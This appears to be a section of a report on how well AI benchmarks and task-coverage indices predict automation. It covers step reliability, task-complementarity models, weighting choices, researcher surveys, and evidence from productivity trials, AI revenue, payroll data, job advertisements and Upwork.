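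In economic models, too, the share of work that AI performs can be much larger than the share of workers who are unemployed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes that displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, but fewer than one in five cognitive workers are unemployed.

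### Reliability across steps

Suppose a court filing takes a paralegal ten steps, each depending on the one before, and an AI system gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole filing is right 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

| Success on each step | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
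| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

An index that counts a step as covered at 95% reliability would put this filing's coverage at 100%, even though the system gets two in five filings wrong.

Steady progress on single tasks can produce a sudden improvement on long sequences of tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI's results on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the paper projects success rates of 88–97% on most text-based tasks by 2030, at the lowest acceptable quality. AI would complete a job that required ten such tasks in a row less than 1% of the time at 60% reliability, 3% at 70%, and between 28% and 74% at the rates projected for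 2030.

These calculations are too pessimistic if errors cluster. If the errors at every step fall on the same difficult filings, the system may complete nearly 95% of filings without a mistake. A checker that finds and fixes four out of five errors would also help, cutting the failure rate at each step from 5% to 1% and raising the success rate for whole filings to 90%. Some jobs also have few steps that depend on earlier ones. A hospital typist's letters are separate, so an error in one does not affect the next.

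### The last tenth of the job

Suppose AI takes over a share s of a worker's time, completely and at no cost, while the remaining tasks take as long as before. The most that output per worker can rise is:

maximum output = 1 / (1 − s) times the old output

Output doubles at s = 50% and rises tenfold at s = 90%. Going from 90% to 95% doubles it again, the same proportional gain as from the first 50 points.

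Checking AI's work reduces the gain from automation. If AI automates 90% of the work in a 40-hour week, four hours of human work remain, so the worker could produce up to ten times as much. If checking takes another four hours, the same work takes eight hours of the worker's time, and output rises only fivefold.

Coverage of 90% also doesn't determine how many people keep their jobs. A hospital with ten typists would need only one if the number of letters stayed the same, but all ten if doctors wanted ten times as many letters. In either case, someone still has to do the remaining tenth of the work, so the job does not meet the definition of full automation.

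### Tasks as complements

Economists describe how tasks combine with a production function. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version that can be written as:

Y = (a₁Y₁^r + a₂Y₂^r + … + aₙYₙ^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) / σ

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is the importance of that task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements and every one is essential. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks "weak links" because the scarcest ones limit total output.

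With the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) set at 0.3, doubling one of two equally important tasks raises output by 25%, and an infinite amount of that task raises output by only 35%. Doubling both doubles output.

Workers can move to the tasks that machines can't do, which raises the ceiling on output. If machines could do 90% of tasks in unlimited amounts and every worker moved to the remaining 10%, output would rise about 27-fold at σ = 0.3. The tenfold ceiling in the previous example assumes that σ is 0, so that every unit of output needs exactly as much human work on the remaining tasks as before. A higher σ raises the ceiling, but output still has one as long as σ is below 1.

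In the model, firms switch a task from people to machines at the point when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gains come afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by at least three percentage points a year in the industries Jones and Tonetti studied. A count of automated tasks can therefore rise well before output does.

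Jones and Tonetti support their low σ with the share of income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen. They also cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how easily capital substitutes for labour, which in their model is an upper limit on σ. All of this evidence comes from a period when machines could not do most cognitive tasks. Their history of which tasks firms automated is also weak, because they got it by asking an AI research tool, a method they call "heroic".

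The paper's simulations show how long weak links might delay faster growth. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last weak links. The paper is a draft, so its numbers may change.

### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In 1986 the failure of a rubber seal, an O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Economists use the name for work in which one bad part can ruin the whole. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to a single worker's tasks, whose qualities multiply:

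Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Suppose a report's quality is the quality of its research multiplied by the quality of its writing, and each of these equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. A worker who divides the day equally produces a report of quality 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does the research at a quality of 0.4, the research is worse than the worker's, but the worker can write all day, so the report's quality rises to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

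Suppose the machine can also write at a quality of 0.4. An index that counts tasks would count the two tasks equally, but if the firm hands over the writing as well, the report's quality falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The firm keeps the worker unless the saved wage is worth more than the lost quality.

Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. They conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace, because the indices average the tasks. They also find that firms may have to automate several tasks together, even if machines improve smoothly. An index could therefore give little warning before a firm automates a whole group of tasks at once.

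How much the quality of one task affects the value of the others depends on the job. The quality of a surgeon's work is probably the product of the quality of each task, since a perfect incision is of little use if the diagnosis was wrong. A call centre can give routine calls to AI and leave the difficult ones to people without either group of calls affecting the other much.

### Whether bottlenecks last

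Weak links hold back automation only while they require human labor, and Restrepo (2025) argues in *We Won't be Missed* that the most important ones will eventually be automated. He divides work into bottlenecks, without which the economy can't keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else grows. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Hospitality, design and customer support may be supplementary.

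Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of computing, and that computing power grows without limit. If only people did one kind of bottleneck work, it would become scarcer relative to everything else, and its price would rise until it exceeded the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Firms would then automate it. Supplementary work never becomes that valuable, so people may keep doing some of it permanently.

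A task index might therefore never reach 100%, even in an economy where machines do everything that growth depends on. The remaining jobs would not protect workers' share of income. In Restrepo's model, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

This argument concerns the long run and gives no dates. Restrepo estimates the human brain's computing power at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Even at the lower figure, matching eight billion brains would take roughly 70,000 data centres like Colossus 2 in Memphis. AI could take over the bottlenecks much sooner if it needed far less computing than a brain for the same work, or if the bottlenecks were only a small part of what people do.

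*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models an economy in which machines take over simple tasks first and then more complex ones. In this model, people always have work if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be and enough very complex tasks exist. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can fall earlier if automation outpaces investment, because too many workers then compete for the remaining tasks. Societies could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, an option from the paper that Nottingham quotes in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*

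Economists who emphasise weak links and forecasters who expect explosive growth often disagree mainly about speed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the divide to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, because the author expects earlier automation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

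Average coverage can't settle this dispute, because it can rise while the hardest tasks stay just as hard for AI. A forecaster would learn more by picking the tasks AI does worst in each occupation and recording how long AI takes to master them.

### A list of tasks that keeps changing

Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours a week on 20 tasks in 2025. By 2035, machines do all 20, and the staff spend 80 hours a week on new tasks. The firm has automated 100% of its work if tasks are weighted by the hours staff spent on them in 2025, but 0% if they are weighted by 2035 hours, because staff no longer spend any time on the automated tasks.

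Weighting tasks by the firm's current spending on them gives a figure between these extremes, but this can also mislead because automated tasks tend to get cheaper. Their share of spending can shrink even as machines do more of them, as happened with computers' share of income.

Davidson weights tasks by their value in 2020, so AI could reach his 100% mark while people still have plenty of newer work. Jones and Tonetti avoid this problem by treating new work as a new way to do an old task. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This keeps the list of tasks fixed but makes each task very broad, so a rater would find it hard to say whether AI can "till the soil" without knowing which method the farmer uses.

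The human standard can also change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence partly by whether AI can outperform a professional who was better than 90% of colleagues in 2025. By the time AI meets that standard, professionals who use AI may be much better than they were in 2025.

New tasks protect jobs only if people do them better or more cheaply than AI when the tasks first appear. In the keynote lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) predicts that future jobs will be radically different and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. A forecaster could test this by measuring AI separately on tasks that employers have recently added. People still have a growing area of work if AI can do 95% of the old tasks but only 30% of the new ones, whereas new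 tasks offer little protection if it can do 95% of both.

### Counting tasks, hours or wages

Even with a fixed list, the result depends on what the percentage counts. Suppose an invented economy has 100 tasks:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Hours a week | Hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work that AI can do | 50 | 300 | $25 |
| Other desk work | 20 | 200 | $60 |
| Physical work | 30 | 500 | $20 |

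If AI can do none of the physical work, its coverage could be any of these:

| Counted by | All work | Desk work only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50% | 71% |
| Hours | 30% | 60% |
| Wages | 25% | 38% |

As with Nilsson's employment test, the right weights depend on the question. Weighting tasks by hours measures how much of people's time AI could free. Weighting them by wages measures how much of the payroll goes to work AI could do, though a high wage may also reflect a licence or a strong union. O*NET doesn't record hours, so anyone who weights by them has to estimate them first, which is the subject of *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026).

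Leaving out physical work raises every figure in this example. The exclusion is reasonable for a forecast about language models, but the figures then describe only desk work, so jobs like roofing no longer lower them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AI could meet this standard while every roofer still had a job, office workers were still needed for a tenth of their tasks, and people were cheaper than AI for the rest.

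### The gap between tasks and occupations in surveys

In the newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI researchers still expect machines to master every task decades before they master every occupation. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date for every occupation is 2098.

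Both dates are earlier than in the 2023 survey, which gave 2047 and 2116. The gap between them has also narrowed, from about a century in the 2022 survey to 69 years in 2023 and 56 in the latest one. Respondents answered in December 2024, so the forecasts don't reflect progress in 2025 and 2026. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts drew its list from conferences where those companies now publish less.

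The reasons covered tasks don't add up to automated jobs cannot justify this gap, because AI Impacts asks about machines that can do *every* task, including the weak links. Completing a court filing from start to finish is also a task, so these machines would have to be reliable across all of its steps.

The same reasons may still help explain the survey answers. Someone who thinks about tasks may picture separate pieces of work, such as translating a page, and overlook what connects them. The survey could not explain the gap, though it suggests that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

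AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two sets of answers into one forecast, with moderate confidence that this is an improvement. A combined forecast would stop people from quoting only the date they prefer, but it would hide how strongly the answers depend on which question was asked. The survey does not show that jobs will take another 56 years to automate after machines can do every task, because different researchers answered the two questions and nobody asked them to estimate that delay.

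## Do the measures predict productivity, revenue and employment?

### Tests that agree with one another

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon agree closely. Epoch AI found that the index correlated highly with the logarithm of the horizon until METR ran short of tasks that models couldn't do. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an even closer fit for Anthropic's own version of the index, which accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the 50% horizon. That analysis used values read off a chart.

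Even so, converting one measure into the other can give a poor estimate for a single model. When Epoch AI launched the index, it matched a gain of five points to roughly one doubling of the horizon. GPT-5 scores 23.8 points above GPT-4, whose horizon is 3.5 minutes, so the rule gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 95 minutes. Its horizon on METR's January 2026 suite is 3.6 hours, more than twice as long. On those figures, one doubling corresponds to about four index points, or between 3.3 and 4.9 given the uncertainty in GPT-4's index value.

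Agreement between these tests is weak evidence about work, partly because newer models do better on nearly every test. Comparing models released in the same month would show more clearly whether a higher index value goes with a longer horizon.

The tests also share much of their content, since both rely heavily on programming and other problems with checkable answers. Their results can therefore agree without showing how well AI does work that neither test covers. If neither includes phoning a client about a missing document, for example, their agreement is not evidence of how well AI would do that part of a paralegal's job.

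The Remote Labor Index provides a better check because its content is different. Claude Fable 5.2, which stood out on Globaia's chart of the ECI, also leads this index. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* reports that the model matched the professional on 41.3% of projects in November 2026, almost twice the next model's score. Most of the projects are visual or audio work judged by people, so the agreement between the two measures is harder to explain by shared content, though it rests on only one model.

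### More code, fewer extra products

METR's 2025 trial with software developers is the best-known case of high test scores without higher productivity. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

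Developers in the trial mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of about an hour. That horizon can be consistent with the slowdown because METR bases horizons on how long tasks take a newcomer, whereas these developers had worked on their projects for years.

The 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out that AI had no effect. METR also considered them unreliable because some developers refused to work without AI or did not submit the tasks they expected it to help with most, so the true saving was probably larger. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to join a trial that might require them to work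 without it.

Studies that count output find bigger changes. He et al. (2026) found that pull requests (proposed changes to a program) rose to 2.09 times their baseline. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

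The gap between coding and releases could arise simply because a release takes more than coding. Suppose coding is a share c of the work, AI makes it k times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before:

releases = 1 / (1 − c + c / k) times the old number

A 180% increase makes k equal to 2.8, which raises releases by 30% if c is about 36%. At that value of c, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%, because people would still have to choose features, test the product and deal with customers.

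This is an illustration, not an estimate of c, because the 180% is the largest effect that Demirer and colleagues found, and more activity doesn't have to mean faster work. The flat downloads could also mean that some of the extra code is worth very little. Under either explanation, a forecast of the supply of useful software based on coding activity would have been far too high.

Effects are harder to find across whole firms. The economist Nick Bloom, quoted by Upwork (2026), says that most of nearly 6,000 executives in a recent survey reported little measurable impact from AI. Executives may overlook small gains, and many of their firms have barely started using AI. Nationally, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also shows no break from recent levels in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output that growth in labour and capital can't explain.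 But large gains in one part of the economy could be hard to see in that measure. If AI raised productivity by 5% in a tenth of the economy, the total would rise by only 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations.

### What customers pay

Revenue has an advantage over test scores because customers judge quality by their own standards, and few firms keep paying for a system that does nothing useful for them. Revenue also reflects uses that no benchmark covers, and it can't saturate as a benchmark does.

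AI Futures Project uses revenue alongside time horizons and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers). Its rule of thumb is that revenue grows about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. At the present pace of 14 points a year, revenue would grow 8.6-fold a year. Ability and revenue have both grown every year, so the rule has the same weakness as the correlation between the ECI and the time horizon. Epoch AI hopes for a link between index points and revenue but does not treat it as established.

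Even after this growth, revenue is tiny compared with what the world's workers are paid. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearly $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's revenue run rate was above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). In Davidson's round numbers, the world produces about $100 trillion a year, and half of that goes to workers.

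($70 billion + $65 billion) / $50 trillion = 0.27%

The wage bill has grown since Davidson wrote, so the true ratio is a little lower. Revenue would have to grow about 370-fold to reach $50 trillion. Under AI Futures Project's rule, that would take 38.5 ECI points, or less than three years at the present pace. The rule will probably fail well before then, because customers would be paying as much for AI as employers now pay for all human labour, which is hard to imagine if AI is cheaper than people.

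Revenue depends on AI's price, not on the wages of the people who would otherwise do the work, so the ratio of 0.27% doesn't measure the share of work that AI does. If all the spending replaced human work at a tenth of the human cost, that work would be worth 2.7% of the wage bill. At a hundredth of the cost, which is roughly what OpenAI found for GDPval tasks before counting any checking, it would be worth 27%. The 27% figure is far too high to be believable, presumably because much of the spending pays for private use, for help with tasks that people still do, or for work that nobody would have hired a person to do. To estimate the share of work from revenue, a forecaster would need to know how much of the spending replaces labour and at what discount.

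Price competition can make revenue fall while automation rises. If the price of transcription drops by two-thirds and a hospital transcribes twice as much, the developer earns a third less from the hospital even though AI does more of the hospital's work. Subsidies also distort revenue. A developer that sells below cost to win customers can report high sales for work that AI does but cannot yet do more cheaply than people at full price.

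Revenue also omits benefits that nobody pays for. Many people use AI for free, and a paralegal who saves ten hours a month with a $20 subscription adds only $20 to the developer's sales. The revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are unaudited, come from unnamed sources and describe different months. They are annualised (recent sales projected over a whole year), so they can overstate what a company will earn if customers leave. Audited accounts that separated business from private customers would make revenue a much better measure.

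### Young workers and everyone else

Stanford's study of payroll records contains the best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab follows 25,000 American firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms had 4.6 million workers with a known occupation. The researchers rank more than 730 occupations by the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs* and divide them into five groups. These are the annual changes in employment since ChatGPT's release:

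| Workers | Most exposed group | Least exposed group |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

Over almost three and a half years, the difference for young workers compounds to about 18%. But they made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample, so the effect on total employment is small. The number of young software developers and customer service workers fell, while the number of young home health aides grew.

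Employment of young workers fell, or grew more slowly, in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks. The researchers found no clear pattern for use that assists the worker. This gives some support for separating automation from augmentation in usage records, although occupations where people delegate a lot may also differ in other ways.

The sample includes only firms that stayed with ADP for all five years, so it misses start-ups founded since 2021. If young programmers now find jobs at new companies instead of old ones, the records would show a drop in their employment even if just as many of them were working.

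Other researchers disagree about whether AI caused the decline. According to a summary by Stanford's researchers, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark as in the United States, but changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged AI use. This counts against the claim that AI replaced the young workers, because if it had, the decline should be larger where people use AI more.

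Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work, because the jobs most exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. The Stanford researchers say their result holds after accounting for remote work and interest rates. The timing is also in dispute. *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026) reports that unemployment risk in exposed jobs was already rising in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

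Most studies of the whole workforce find little or no relationship between AI exposure and employment. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship in the monthly survey behind the official American figures, and a later study found the same after allowing for other differences between occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag also found no aggregate effect. Johnston and Makridis found that employment grew in more exposed sectors. These findings are compatible with a decline among young workers, because a large change in 7.4% of the workforce barely changes the total.

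### Hiring and the time horizon

Job advertisements should respond to AI sooner than employment does, because a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. According to IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026), an extra ten percentage points of exposure to AI was associated with 12.4% lower growth in vacancies in France, 10.8% in Germany and 10.2% in Sweden between ChatGPT's release and the third quarter of 2026. The comparison is between occupations in the same sector, which removes the effect of sector-wide slumps but doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

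The French slowdown affected jobs at every level of experience. Exposure was associated with 14% lower vacancy growth for jobs requiring less than a year's experience and 16% lower growth for those requiring more than four years, a difference that isn't statistically significant. This can be reconciled with the Stanford result, because experienced people mostly have jobs already and can stay in them, while young people depend on new vacancies. An equal slowdown in hiring at all levels would therefore reduce employment among the young first.

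The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has come closest to testing whether a measure of AI ability predicts hiring. Its economists compared demand for AI-exposed occupations with the length of task that AI could complete at the time. The Indian Express' *IMF data shows hiring trends across Asia fell 10% in AI-exposed roles* reports the results from 40 million job advertisements in 19 Asian economies. Demand hardly changed while AI could do only tasks that take a person seconds. By the time AI could do hour-long tasks, such as fixing bugs in a small code library, demand for exposed jobs had fallen by nearly 10% relative to other jobs. Demand fell no further when AI became able to do day-long tasks.

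A larger IMF study of more than 700 million advertisements in 110 economies found the same levelling off, according to SunStar's *IMF: AI shifts jobs, raises demand for new skills*. The average decline over the whole period was about 6%, but it was around 9.5% for exposed jobs where AI has little scope to complement the worker and 4.7% for those where it has more. Exposure alone is a poor guide to the size of the effect. UDN's *AI衝擊亞洲就業市場 IMF：相關職缺需求降1成* reports that the IMF has found no clear effect on wages.

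On this evidence, the time horizon did not predict hiring after it passed one hour, but the test may have come too early. The longest horizon METR had measured was about an hour in February 2025 and 12 hours a year later. The Asian data end in April 2026, so firms had only months to respond to models that could do day-long tasks. Rising demand for people who can work with AI may also have offset some of the decline. Demand for workers is growing faster at the roughly 6% of Asian firms that ask for AI skills than at other firms. But firms that are growing anyway may be more willing to try new technology, so this doesn't mean that AI skills create jobs.

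### Upwork, where ability and demand meet

The freelance website Upwork allows a more direct comparison of what AI can do and what clients still buy. Most projects in the Remote Labor Index come from there, and clients can switch to AI quickly because they can stop posting projects without dismissing anyone or reorganising a department.

Demand for freelance work fell before AI did well on the Remote Labor Index. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites a count by the data company Vollna showing that job postings fell in 11 of 12 categories in 2025. Postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. The best score on the index in October 2025 was 2.5%.

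The decline in writing is easy to explain, because the index left out content writing on the grounds that AI could already do much of it. The decline in IT is harder to explain, since AI still often fails the programming projects in the index. Clients may get usable code from AI by trying many times and correcting it as they go, which the index doesn't allow. Or they may have cut their IT projects for reasons unrelated to AI.

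Scores then rose quickly, while spending on Upwork hardly moved. The value of all transactions on Upwork fell by about 4% to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, as IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports, and spending per active client reached a record. Most of the lost projects must have been small. Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts worth $500 or less. Spending fell more at its rival Fiverr, where the number of buyers dropped from 3.3 million to 2.4 million in a year while spending per buyer rose by 12.9%. Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by about 18%.

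AI appears to have already taken a large part of the market by number of postings but little of it by total value, so a forecast about projects would differ from one about money. The number of projects matters more to someone who makes a living writing $50 articles.

Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied which freelancers clients hire, not how much work they buy. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They used a statistical model to predict each freelancer's number of contracts from their hourly rate and from signs of skill, such as education, past work and client ratings. They then calculated how much the rate and the signs of skill each contributed to the predictions, and compared how this changed after ChatGPT's release in categories with high and low exposure scores.

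In the most exposed categories, signs of skill became about 7.8% less important than they would have been in a category with no exposure, and price became about 1.1% more important. Clients also moved towards cheaper freelancers. Siddiq and Zhang interpret this as commoditisation, in which clients treat workers as interchangeable. If any translator with AI produces an acceptable text, clients have less reason to pay for 20 years of experience. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that the number of contracts in exposed categories also fell, by about 7%.

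The effects were largest towards the end of the period, so the market was probably still adjusting. Siddiq and Zhang saw most of each profile only as it was in March 2026, and their data left out freelancers who had closed their accounts. If AI drove many people off the site, the true fall in contracts was larger. Their measure of AI is an exposure score, so the study shows that exposure ratings from 2023 predicted where clients' behaviour would change, but not that better AI caused each later change.

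OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that freelance demand is shifting as AI use grows and that AI-related projects are larger. MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) gives the figures. Among postings in the same subcategory and month, AI-related projects had about 52% higher fixed budgets and took about 41% more hours over the first 90 days, but offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher.

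In July, Upwork had reported that freelancers who do AI work earn 34% more per hour. Both results can be true, because AI work is more common in fields that already pay well, and comparing similar work removes that advantage. The July figure also measures earnings, while the later one measures advertised rates. Neither measures how much work AI has taken from freelancers, because a client who uses AI instead of hiring someone doesn't post a job. Both companies also benefit from the message that AI creates work.

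Prices and quantities can move in opposite directions here as well. Upwork reports that contracts for creative production with generative AI grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings from this work rose by about 65%.

### Twelve signs of a transformed economy

If machines could do nearly all work, the effects should eventually show up in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 American indicators of what it calls transformation. It uses the term for explosive growth that occurs because capital can replace labour so well that investment alone keeps the economy growing. As of May 2026, seven indicators showed no evidence of transformation, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. The researchers see no decisive evidence in the set as a whole.

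Even the strong evidence may have little to do with AI. One of the two indicators with strong evidence is capital's share of income, which would approach 100% if machines did all the work. It has been rising for a long time, so its latest increase could simply continue the old trend. Computers and similar equipment as a share of all business equipment is an indicator with mild evidence. That share has recovered since 2015, but only to its early-2000s level.

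These indicators test for a much larger change than the automation of some office jobs. A country could lose a tenth of its clerical jobs without explosive growth, and the count would stay near seven, three and two. The tracker will be most useful for checking forecasts of full automation, which imply that most of the 12 indicators should move together within a few years.

### Slow adoption or invalid scores

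One explanation for why scores have risen so much faster than productivity or unemployment is that the scores are right and firms are slow to adopt AI. An IMF workshop on AI listed obstacles including electricity supply, the organisation of firms and tasks that require someone to be physically present. Around a fifth of American firms use AI, so even a large effect at those firms would look small in the total. If they did a fifth of all hiring for jobs exposed to AI and each cut that hiring by 10%, total hiring for those jobs would fall by 2%.

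The other explanation is that the scores are invalid measures of work. AI may do well on well-defined, checkable tasks without being able to do much of what employers pay for, in which case firms are right not to replace their staff. If slow adoption is the explanation, today's models will go on displacing work for years even if AI stops improving, whereas if the scores are invalid, AI will displace little more work until it gets better at the parts of jobs that the tests omit.

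Employment totals can't separate these explanations, because both predict small changes now. These observations could:

| Observation | If adoption is slow | If the scores are invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of one unchanged model over several years | They keep growing | They stay small |
| Firms that have rebuilt their work around AI | Gains close to what the scores imply | Gains much smaller than the scores imply |
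| Blind trials on ordinary work, with all the necessary tools | AI does about as well as on tests | AI does much worse |
| Markets where customers can switch in a day | Demand falls soon after scores rise | Demand hardly follows scores |

The existing evidence is mixed. Software developers adopted AI quickly, so slow adoption is a poor explanation for software releases rising by only 30%. Coding tests may measure coding accurately and still predict finished products poorly, because coding is only part of the work. Slow adoption also can't explain why all six models in Epoch's staff trial fell short of the standard for an employee, since they were given the work directly.

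Upwork's small contracts suggest that slow adoption may explain why AI has had less effect in offices. Upwork clients can switch to AI without reorganising anything, and their demand for writing and translation, which language models do well on tests, fell within three years of ChatGPT's release. A company whose own staff write and translate may need longer to make the same change. The evidence would be stronger if demand had fallen most in the categories where AI had improved most. To check this, Upwork could publish postings and prices for each category of the Remote Labor Index every quarter, alongside AI's success rate in that category.

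The most useful experiment would keep the model fixed. A hospital group could give the same transcription system to half of its hospitals, chosen at random, and leave it unchanged for two years. It would record the cost of each accurate letter, including correction time, and how many typists each hospital employed. If costs kept falling as staff reorganised their work, the early results would have understated what the system could do. If costs stopped falling after the first month, waiting longer would not reduce them further. Few employers would want to use a two-year-old model for research, but many will keep an old system because replacing it is a nuisance, and researchers could study those employers.
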